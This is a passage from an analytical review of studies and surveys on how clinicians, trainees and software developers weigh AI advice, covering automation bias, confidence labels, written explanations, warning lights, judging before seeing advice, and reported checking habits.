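Experience made Küper's dermatologists less willing to rely on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make them more accurate. In signal detection terms, the more experienced ones mainly had a higher threshold for accepting advice, with no sign that they were better at telling good advice from bad.

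Radiology residents in Turkey got better at judging AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents 15 written breast imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half of the estimates were wrong, by at least 33 percentage points. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

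The early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the estimates were correct, but in only 45.3% when they were wrong. For malignant cases, where a wrong estimate could make a cancer seem harmless, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, from 90.7% with correct estimates to 89.3% with wrong ones.

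The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents gave correct estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1. For the early-stage residents, the medians were 4 and 3. They seem to have doubted the wrong estimates but not known enough to reject them. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury's study, who trusted wrong recommendations less but accepted half of them, may have been in a similar position.

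Each group had only ten residents, so the size of this difference is uncertain. The cases were also written descriptions, drafted by an LLM and each checked by two radiologists. An advanced resident who read that a lesion had typical features of cancer could see at once that a low risk estimate made no sense. This might have been harder with a real scan, where she would have had to notice the features herself. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested a less clear-cut kind of diagnosis. Clinicians' accuracy was 62.5% when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and those who had completed their training relied on it differently from those who had not.

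Expertise therefore seems to protect people from bad advice mainly when it lets them see what is wrong with it. Years of practice may only make professionals more confident in their own opinions, which helps those who are usually better than the AI but hurts the rest.

### Why the results differ so much

Ease of checking may explain some of the differences that expertise doesn't. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped in mammography and colonoscopy because the system points to a spot that the doctor can inspect with little effort. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as working it out from the start. He presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

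*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to record where ten British breast-screening readers looked as they read mammograms with and without AI prompts. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports that the readers handled false alarms well. But on cancers that the AI had missed, Sánchez reports, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. When the AI misses a cancer, the reader has to search the whole image instead of checking a marked spot, and a reader who assumes that the AI has already searched it may not look as hard. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, which was not enough to prevent these errors of omission.

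Ease of checking cannot explain Küper's results, though. Her dermatologists saw only a number on a slider, with no explanation, and could do little to check it except look at the picture again. They may have relied on it so little because they had already given their own answer and would have had to admit it was wrong. Vinas's participants saw the AI's label before they decided. But the two studies also used different specialists, tasks and ways of recruiting, so comparing them cannot settle whether the order matters.

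The share of wrong advice also varied, from 5 in 24 in Küper's study to half in the altered version of Qazi's. A high share inflates the total harm. On the rough estimate above, wrong advice reduced the accuracy of leading diagnoses in Qazi's trial by about 29 percentage points in the cases where it appeared. With errors in half the cases, the average loss across all cases is about 14 points. With errors in 5% of cases, it would be about 1.4 points, and a modest benefit from correct advice in the other 95% could outweigh it.

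But the loss per error might change with how often errors occur. People who keep running into errors have reason to become more careful, while people who see one error in 20 cases may stop looking for them. The students in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of their aid's wrong directives, perhaps partly because it was right 94% of the time. Experiments with many planted errors could therefore exaggerate the total harm and still underestimate how likely a professional is to miss a rare error.

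Professionals who are easily misled can still do better with AI than without it. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also reduced the workload by 44%. The trial showed that the AI's help outweighed any errors it caused, but did not measure how often it misled the radiologists.

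### Applying the results outside medicine

All of these experiments involved medical decisions, and most of the tasks had a single right answer that the researchers knew. Lawyers, auditors and software developers have a different mix of easy and hard checks to make, so the error rates above are unlikely to apply to them.

The distinction between errors a person can inspect and errors of omission probably does apply to other professions. A lawyer can look up a case cited in an AI memo within minutes, but she may have to repeat the research to discover that the memo left out an important precedent. An auditor can examine a payment the software flagged as suspicious much more easily than she can find a fraudulent one among thousands it did not flag. A developer can run AI-written code against a set of tests, which is an easier check than a physician usually has, but the tests will not reveal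 a security flaw that nobody thought to test for. If these professionals respond as the radiologists did, the AI's omissions would put them at more risk than wrong claims they could check.

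## Experiments on displays and workflows meant to calibrate trust

If experience often fails to protect professionals from wrong AI advice, employers could instead change how software delivers the advice. Researchers have tested software that shows how confident the AI is, gives its reasons, flags doubtful cases, or asks people for their own answer first.

A good design makes people accept less wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. Achieving only one is easy, since software that hid every recommendation would stop people from accepting wrong ones. Overall accuracy combines the two results in proportions that depend on how much of the advice is wrong.

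Suppose a warning reduces acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30% and acceptance of right advice from 90% to 80%. In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, the share of correct decisions rises from 70% to 75%, so the warning appears to help. At work, where perhaps 5% of the advice is wrong, the same warning lowers that share from 88% to 79.5%.

### Confidence scores

An AI's confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To be useful, the scores also need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the pharmacist's software is right 94% of the time and shows "94%" beside every recommendation, its scores are perfectly calibrated but do not help her decide which recommendations to check.

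Fregosi and colleagues tested the effects of confidence labels that matched the correctness of an AI's advice and labels that didn't. They asked 184 lay people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 10 of them. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On 8 puzzles the label suited the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On 7 puzzles the labels were reversed, and on the other 5 the AI expressed medium confidence.

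The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with suitable labels, but by only 2 points on those with reversed labels. Fregosi and colleagues also report the odds that people changed their answers, which convert roughly into the following shares.

| | AI expressed high confidence | AI expressed low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong at first, AI right: person ended up right | Almost two-thirds | About one in seven |
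| Person right at first, AI wrong: person ended up wrong | About a third | About one in eight |

Low-confidence labels helped people reject wrong advice, but also led them to reject most of the right advice. Such a label therefore makes people more cautious without itself improving their judgement, which helps only if it appears mainly on wrong advice.

The suitable labels in this experiment were a nearly perfect guide to whether the AI was right, because high confidence always meant that it was. No real system has confidence scores that good, so the 20-point gain is close to the most that such labels could achieve on these puzzles. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

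Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Their ratings depended much less on whether the labels suited the advice (2.21 against 2.09). A vendor that tuned its product to please users would therefore have a reason to make it sound more confident, even if users then made worse decisions.

Smaller errors in the confidence scores also matter. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They were right about 65% of the time on their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

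Li and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 126 people each time. In the second version, they told participants beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos. In the table, the misuse rate rises as people follow more wrong advice, and the disuse rate rises as they reject more correct advice.

| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration? | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from advice |
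|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

An error of ten points in the AI's average confidence score lowered participants' accuracy by around 5 points, and few noticed the error. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence without help, compared with 74% with help. With help, participants followed less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, and their accuracy hardly improved.

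The AI was still right 70% of the time, so learning that its scores were too high gave participants a reason to discount the scores but not the answers. Yet their trust in its answers also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4. They may have overcorrected because Li and colleagues explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Fixing the scores worked much better than warning people about them. Similarly, in the skin lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, telling people about an AI's limitations had only small and inconsistent effects.

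### How an overconfident score misdirects checking

Li and colleagues varied the average score, but an AI can also be overconfident about only some kinds of cases. Suppose the pharmacist receives 100 dose recommendations, 80 for adults and 20 for newborns, and has time to check 20 of them. The AI gets 4 of the adult doses and 8 of the newborn doses wrong. Assume that a check catches every error.

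| Confidence shown | What she checks | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults 95%, newborns 60% (accurate) | The 20 newborns | 8 | 4 |
| Adults 99%, newborns 64% | The 20 newborns | 8 | 4 |
| None | 20 at random | 2.4 on average | 9.6 |
| Adults 90%, newborns 98% | 20 of the adults | 1 on average | 11 |

In the second row, every score is four points too high, but she still checks the right patients. In the last row, the average score is also about four points too high (91.6%, when the software is right 88% of the time), but the excess is concentrated in the newborns' scores. Because of these scores, she checks the adults and catches fewer errors than she would by choosing at random. A hospital that compared only the average score with the average accuracy would find both sets of scores about equally good. It needs to test the scores separately for each kind of patient.

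Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. This makes sense when people follow good advice too rarely, like the dermatologists who kept to their own diagnoses. But the exaggeration would also make wrong advice more persuasive, and a professional who discovered it would have good reason to ignore the AI's confidence scores afterwards.

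### Written reasons

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM's written explanations help people judge its advice. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an LLM's recommendation to pass or reject each innovation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

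The entries came from an MIT innovation challenge, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the technology consultancy Okoone's article about the 2026 version of the study. The researchers judged decisions against the views of four human experts, so a "wrong" decision is one the experts disagreed with. Nobody yet knew which innovations would succeed.

Evaluators who saw the LLM's recommendations agreed with them about 75% of the time, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. Evaluators who worked without AI reached the same verdict as the LLM 54% of the time, so the recommendations raised agreement by about 21 percentage points.

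Accounts of the study differ on how the AI's reasons affected decisions. In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues found that AI advice led to better decisions than no AI, with or without reasons, but that reasons made people comply more without improving their decisions further. Okoone reports that in the 2026 version, recommendations without reasons brought evaluators closer to the experts, and adding reasons removed this benefit.

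Explanations seem to have made evaluators more inclined to defer to incorrect AI decisions, according to *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, APH Networks' repost of a Computerworld report. The effect was strongest when the LLM recommended rejection. In those cases, explanations led evaluators to turn down more of the weak entries, but also more of those that the experts wanted to advance. This trade-off might suit a bank screening payments for fraud better than a competition looking for unusual ideas.

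Written reasons, like fluent prose, can be convincing even when the recommendation is wrong. An LLM can write a coherent case for rejecting almost any early-stage proposal, good or bad, because almost all of them have an unproven market and a small team. An evaluator who reads such a case may feel that she understands the decision better, but she would have felt the same if the LLM had been wrong. The reasons also draw her attention to the proposal's weaknesses, though she might have found a case in its favour just as convincing.

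A professional can learn something from a reason if she can test it. She can check "The team has no engineer" against the application form, but "The market is crowded" is much harder to check there. Similarly, the pharmacist can compare "kidney function was 28 on Tuesday" with the blood results, but "caution is advisable in patients with reduced kidney function" would sound sensible whether the dose was right or wrong. Even a true and checkable reason may not justify the advice, so she still has to ask whether the dose follows from it.

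Explanations have also done little to help clinicians working with a biased model. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased AI were right 61.7% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 63.9% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's trade report *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

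### Warnings about a particular case

In their second trial, Qazi and colleagues combined general information about accuracy with case-specific warnings. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of them. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

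The rating was based on how much confidence three LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, expressed in the recommendation. Under Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, the light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. GPT-5.1 was apparently also the model that gave the advice.

Physicians who saw the ratings and lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's first trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points. If the two trials are comparable, the ratings and lights offset about half of that loss, although the interval allows for anything from a tenth to nearly all of it.

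The 7.6-point gain is an average over vignettes with right and wrong advice. The warnings may have raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong and had no effect when it was right, or they may have raised scores by about 20 points when it was wrong and lowered them by about 5 when it was right. The second pattern would be far less attractive at work, where most advice is right.

We also can't determine from the trial which part of the display helped. The accuracy figure might have made physicians warier of every recommendation, while the light might have directed them to the errors. Half the recommendations were wrong, so any accuracy figure well above 50% would have made the advice look better than it was. To separate the effects, researchers could give some physicians only the accuracy figure and others only the light.

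### When the warning light is wrong

Averaging several models works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of the three models would miss 30% of wrong recommendations. All three would miss the same 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if they failed independently, and the same 30% if they always failed on the same cases. The real figure is probably in between, since LLMs learn from much of the same text.

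The trial may also have made errors unusually easy for the lights to flag. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so the models were checking for mistakes that no LLM had made. In ordinary use they would have to detect errors that an LLM generated itself, and a model that produced faulty reasoning may well rate it as correct when checking it.

Suppose that 10 recommendations are wrong, and that the light is green for 3 of them and flags the other 7. Without the light, a physician would catch 4 of the 10 errors. With it, she examines the flagged recommendations closely and catches 6 of the 7 errors, but she stops examining the green ones and misses all 3. She catches more errors overall, so the light is worth having, but her chance of catching each error that gets a green light falls from 40% to zero.

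When a red light appears beside correct advice, the physician loses time checking the advice and may reject it. The closest evidence on this problem, and on green lights beside wrong advice, comes from the reversed confidence labels in Fregosi's puzzles. People rarely took correct advice labeled low confidence, and they gave up their own correct answers more often when wrong advice was labeled high confidence. A direct test would show some physicians a green light beside wrong advice and a red light beside correct advice, and compare them with physicians who saw no light.

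### Judging before seeing the advice

Designers can also leave the advice as it is and change when people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in a 2021 paper, *To trust or to think*. They called it cognitive forcing, which means making people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Their designs included asking participants for their own answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An employer who chose a design based on staff preference might therefore pick the least effective one.

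*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the same approach on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and analysed the results of 218. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then change their answers. Another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI.

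Half of the recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes, completed his work and took part in other ways. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that his silence meant he was not engaged. A trainee who had already read the scenario closely enough to answer would probably remember the notes and the completed work.

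| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Fully correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first clearly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. It seems not to have reduced acceptance of right advice, but this is less certain. Yan's confidence interval for the effect of judging first on trainees' accuracy when the advice was right runs from a loss of roughly 12 points to a gain of 3.

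The uncertainty about how much judging first reduces accuracy on right advice matters because most advice at work is right. If judging first gains 16.2 points on wrong advice and loses 1 point on right advice, it improves overall accuracy whenever more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. If the loss is 12 points, that threshold rises to about 43%. A larger experiment could narrow this range, but it would need many more cases with right advice.

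The trainees who judged first still changed some of their answers, from wrong to right in 19.5% of the cases with right advice and from right to wrong in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice. Küper's dermatologists also answered first but corrected themselves much less often. They were experienced specialists and may have been more confident in their first answers.

Yan notes that the two AI groups differed in more than the order of advice and judgment. Those who saw the advice first were also prompted to reread the scenario, and only the other group had to produce an answer unaided. A panel of seven experts set the correct answers, but classroom decisions often have more than one defensible answer. Two weeks later, without AI, the group that had judged first was right 47% of the time and the other AI group 41%. This difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show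 that judging first builds lasting skill.

### The AI as first or second opinion

A trial with physicians had a different result on whether the AI's analysis should come before or after the physician's own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians diagnosed up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a collaborator. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave their own first. The system also summarized where the two agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis.

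Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The physicians in the second-opinion group scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. Afterward, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Part of this improvement may come from looking at the case again, since no group took a second look without AI.

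This does not contradict Yan's result. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI scored 87% alone, compared with the physicians' 75%. When advice is that good, people will do well with an order that makes them follow it more. Half the advice in Yan's experiment was wrong, so people did better with an order that made them follow it less. Everett's trial did not separate right from wrong advice, so we do not know whether seeing the AI first also led physicians to accept more of its errors.

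Another problem with the second-opinion design was that physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and this seems to have influenced the AI even though the researchers had told it to ignore those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when the physician went first, but only 3% when the AI went first. A physician who sees her own three diagnoses in the AI's list may take this as independent support, when the AI has partly repeated them.

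The solution is to have the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, even if she sees its analysis later. What each is shown first can be decided separately, and both can work independently.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gains, because physicians in Goh's trial had barely benefited from ordinary GPT-4 on the same vignettes. But by then people were also more familiar with AI. Only 8% of Everett's physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's. A fair comparison would randomly assign physicians to the ordinary or the collaborative version.

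### A worked design for checking doses

The earlier example of the pharmacist with 100 dose recommendations and time to check 20 illustrates how these results might fit together. None of the experiments tested the whole design below, or any part of it on pharmacists.

The hospital would first run the software on old prescriptions for which it knows the right dose. It would compare the software's confidence scores with its accuracy separately for adults, newborns and other groups. The pharmacist would see the scores only if they were higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones in every group. Otherwise, the hospital would hide the scores until the vendor had corrected them, since Li's participants gained little from learning that an AI's confidence scores were wrong. Those participants were members of the public looking at city photos, and pharmacists might make better use of such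 a warning.

For the 20 newborns, the software would withhold its recommendation until the pharmacist had entered her own dose. Yan's results suggest that this would make her less likely to copy a wrong dose. Working out her own doses would take much of her checking time, but with 8 errors in 20 recommendations, a four-minute check that catches 80% of errors saves time overall if a missed error would take more than about 12 minutes to deal with. The software would calculate its dose before receiving hers, because Everett's AI changed its answers to match the physicians'. A conventional dosing program would not do this, but an LLM might.

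For the 80 adults, she would see the recommendation before answering. Everett's physicians did at least as well this way as when they answered first, but their AI was better at the task than they were. The hospital would therefore need to check whether the software does better than its pharmacists on adult doses, and require them to answer first if it does not.

Beside each recommendation, the software would show the latest kidney result with its date, the patient's weight, and the relevant line of the dosing reference. It would not add a paragraph arguing for the dose, since the reasons given in Lane's experiment persuaded evaluators without improving their decisions. That experiment did not test short, checkable facts in place of an argument, so this step is a guess about what would work better.

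A separate program would calculate each dose from the published rules and show a warning when its answer differed from the software's. Qazi's trial suggests that such case-specific warnings can help. A rule-based program should share fewer mistakes with an LLM than another LLM would, but both would be wrong if somebody entered the wrong weight. The pharmacist would therefore check a few unflagged adult doses at random on each shift. If she checked 5 per shift and 2% of the unflagged doses were wrong, she would find about 10 errors in 100 shifts, assuming she caught them all. The hospital could use these checks to estimate how often its warnings miss an error, though the checks would find very few of the missed errors.

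Finally, the hospital would test the design by giving pharmacists a mix of right and wrong recommendations from old cases, with and without the new display. Suppose the display lowers acceptance of wrong recommendations from 40% to 20%, and of right ones from 90% to 88%. If 5% of recommendations are wrong in ordinary work, the effect on 1,000 recommendations would be as follows.

| | Old display | New design |
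|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 95 | 114 |

The new design would prevent 10 wrong doses but cause 19 more needless rejections. Ignoring the time it takes, it would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong dose were more than about twice as harmful as rejecting a right one. Pharmacists might be more alert during the test than on an ordinary shift, particularly if they guessed that some errors were planted.

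The hospital would need to measure the small change in acceptance of right recommendations more precisely than the large change in acceptance of wrong ones. If the true drop for right recommendations were 10 points instead of 2, the design would cause 95 extra rejections per 1,000 recommendations instead of 19. A test with 50 right recommendations under each display could easily fail to distinguish a 2-point drop from a 10-point drop, so most of the old cases in the test should be ones where the software was right.

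## What professionals say they check and what records of use show

Because professionals may be more careful than usual during a test, researchers also survey them and study records of their ordinary work. Surveys reach tens of thousands of people but depend on what those people remember and are willing to admit. Records avoid that problem, but they cover only what happened inside the software that kept them.

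### Doubting the output and using it anyway

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Over 32,000 of them were workers, and 58% of employees intentionally used AI in their jobs, according to Melbourne Business School. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Yet only 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, according to *Global Study*, Jersey Finance's summary of the findings.

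These figures do not establish that people use AI output unchecked while distrusting it, because the 66% who relied on it unchecked are a share of employees, while the 46% who were willing to trust AI are a share of all respondents. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 20% would have to do both, since the 66% and the 54% who were unwilling to trust AI add up to 120%. The 66% also does not distinguish someone who once forwarded an unchecked meeting summary from someone who never checks anything.

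Sonar, which sells software for checking code quality, surveyed over 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year, according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese trade report. Of these developers, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). The other 52% skipped the check at least sometimes. Since only 4% of the developers fully trusted the code, at least 48% did not fully trust it and still sometimes left it unchecked.

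These developers may only slightly resemble the pharmacist who approves the lower dose despite her doubts. A developer who thinks the AI is right 99 times in 100 and skips one check in a year would still count as not fully trusting it and not always checking. Skipping checks can also be sensible when an error would do little harm, as may be true of prototypes. Of those surveyed, 88% used AI for prototypes and 58% used it for mission-critical services, but the reported figures do not show in which of these projects the developers skipped their checks.

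Some developers may have skipped checks because checking is hard work, not because they trusted the code. In the same survey, 38% said AI-generated code takes more effort to review than code written by people. Nearly all respondents (95%) spent some time reviewing or correcting AI code, so few can have accepted everything. Sonar has a commercial interest in showing that developers need help with checking.

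### What developers mean when they say they trust AI

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked developers in its 2026 survey how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow. The survey had 30,903 respondents from 169 countries, who answered between 23 June and 5 August, according to Libnanews' *Developers*. Stack Overflow (2026) gives 14,304 people's answers to the trust question.

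| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

About 81% of the developers chose one of the top three answers, which make trust depend on the stakes or on how easily they can check the AI's work. Someone who trusted AI blindly would consider neither. This suggests that few developers would say they trust AI blindly, and even those who trust it with important decisions may check it first.

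People who say when they trust AI have not said when they check it. A developer who says she trusts output that is easy to verify may run the tests every time, or she may be reassured just by being able to run them. Her answer also leaves open whether she rejects output that is hard to verify or uses it with misgivings.

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of developers now trust AI output to some degree, up from 31% a year earlier. The 87% combines four answers that express some trust, and most of the rise may come from the new answer options. In the 2025 survey, 46% of developers said they did not trust the accuracy of AI tools, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Many of them might have said in 2026 that they trusted AI for low-risk tasks only, which would include them in the 87% even if their views had not changed.

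The respondents also volunteered, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's website, blog or mailing list. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent developers in general. People who regularly read other programmers' answers may be keener than other developers to compare an AI's answer with a human one.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that those who develop with AI use it mainly to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on. Developers may rely on AI less where errors do more harm, but the tools may also be less useful for this work, or employers may forbid it.

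Among respondents, 93% said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources. But only 16% reported visiting Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, a smaller share than in 2025. Wanting a citation doesn't mean someone will open it, though respondents may have checked sources elsewhere.

Commentators have still treated the surveys as evidence that developers check AI output. *Stack Overflow Survey* (Waters, 2026), an article about the 2025 results, calls "trust but verify" the default way developers work. In TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, Stack Overflow's chief executive says of the 2026 results that developers' scepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard". Scepticism protects a project only when it leads someone to find an error, and about half of the developers Sonar surveyed were sceptical but did not always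 check.

### What counts as a check

Surveys about checking can also give very different impressions depending on the question. Inc. Russia reports that in a 2026 survey of 377 specialists in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering managers, 82% said that people at their company still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand. In Sonar's survey, 48% said that they always check. A developer whose company reviews everything except a few prototypes would count towards LeadDev's 82% but would have to tell Sonar that they do not always check.

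The reviews also varied in depth. In LeadDev's survey, 58% grasped only the general intent of the code, and another 11% mainly checked whether it ran and passed automated tests. Suppose a detailed reading catches 80% of faulty changes and a quick reading for general intent catches 30%. A developer could truthfully describe both as manual review, but of 20 faulty changes, 4 would get past the detailed reading and 14 past the quick one.

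Only 22% of these companies tracked defects discovered after release, so few could find out how well their reviews worked. More of them (30%) tracked spending on running AI models. And 47% had AI agents review code that the same systems had written, although a model may miss its own errors.

Developers who spend more time on review do not necessarily review more closely. In a survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, 58% said they needed more time to review AI output, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report. If a developer's weekly review time rises from five hours to six while the amount of code she reviews doubles, she spends 40% less time on each line.

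JetBrains also found that 60% of developers with one or two years of experience rated AI's solutions better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. Tseng and Fogg would expect beginners to be more gullible, but the beginners may be right, since their own code is probably worse than that of experienced developers.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) in many occupations to describe times they had used generative AI in their jobs, and collected 936 examples. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability.

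This fits the idea that people check less when they trust the AI, but it does not show that they trusted it too much. The AI may have been reliable on those tasks, and the researchers had no independent measure of whether its output was right. People also rated their confidence and effort from memory. Someone who found a task easy with AI's help might report little critical thinking even if she read the result carefully, and someone careless may be unaware of errors she never looked for.

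Much of this evidence concerns software, where people can often test the AI's output by running it. A lawyer cannot test a contract clause this way to see whether it holds up in court, so lawyers and physicians might report quite different checking habits.

### What people ask once the work looks finished

Conversations with an AI system record some of users' checks as they happen. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's AI system, Claude, from one week in January 2026. Another Anthropic model marked whether each conversation contained each of 11 kinds of behaviour, such as questioning Claude's reasoning.

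In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. People in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

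The gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since random variation across this many conversations would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points. How much they matter in practice depends on the starting rates. A fall of 3.7 points from 50% would be minor, but from 10% it would mean losing more than a third of the fact-checking.

People also refined their requests more often in artifact conversations, by 9.7 percentage points. Conversations with such refinement were 5.6 times as likely as others to include questions about Claude's reasoning, so we might have expected more questioning when Claude produced an artifact. The gap in questioning would probably be wider if Anthropic compared only conversations in which people refined their requests.

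These are correlations, and Anthropic offers several explanations. Polished work may seem to need no more checking, much as fluent prose can make advice more believable. People may also be making things where facts matter less, such as the layout of an app. Or they may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague.

The last explanation could account for the whole gap. Suppose people check Claude's work in 40 of every 100 conversations, with or without an artifact. Without an artifact, they do 20 of these checks in the chat and 20 elsewhere. With one, they do 15 in the chat and 25 elsewhere, because code is easier to test by running it. The records would show a drop of 5 percentage points even though people checked just as often.

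To rule this out, Anthropic would have to observe what people did after they left the chat. It would also need to know who they were, since its sample covers Claude.ai users in general, not only people at work. It did not measure whether Claude's answers were right, so the conversations cannot show whether people would have caught errors by asking the missing questions.

### Red alerts in Nairobi clinics

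*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) recorded what clinicians in Kenya did with AI advice and then measured the quality of their decisions. The study took place at Penda Health, whose primary care clinics in Nairobi are staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult used GPT-4o to review each visit while the clinician typed up the notes.

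AI Consult responded with a green, yellow or red light. Green meant it had found no concerns. Yellow appeared as a bell that the clinician could open or ignore. Red brought up a warning that she had to acknowledge before continuing, though she could leave her decision unchanged. If she changed something, the tool reviewed the visit again.

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed 20,589 visits to the 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to the 49 without it. The software also ran on visits to clinicians without the tool and recorded which lights it would have shown them, so the researchers could see how often problems disappeared without an alert.

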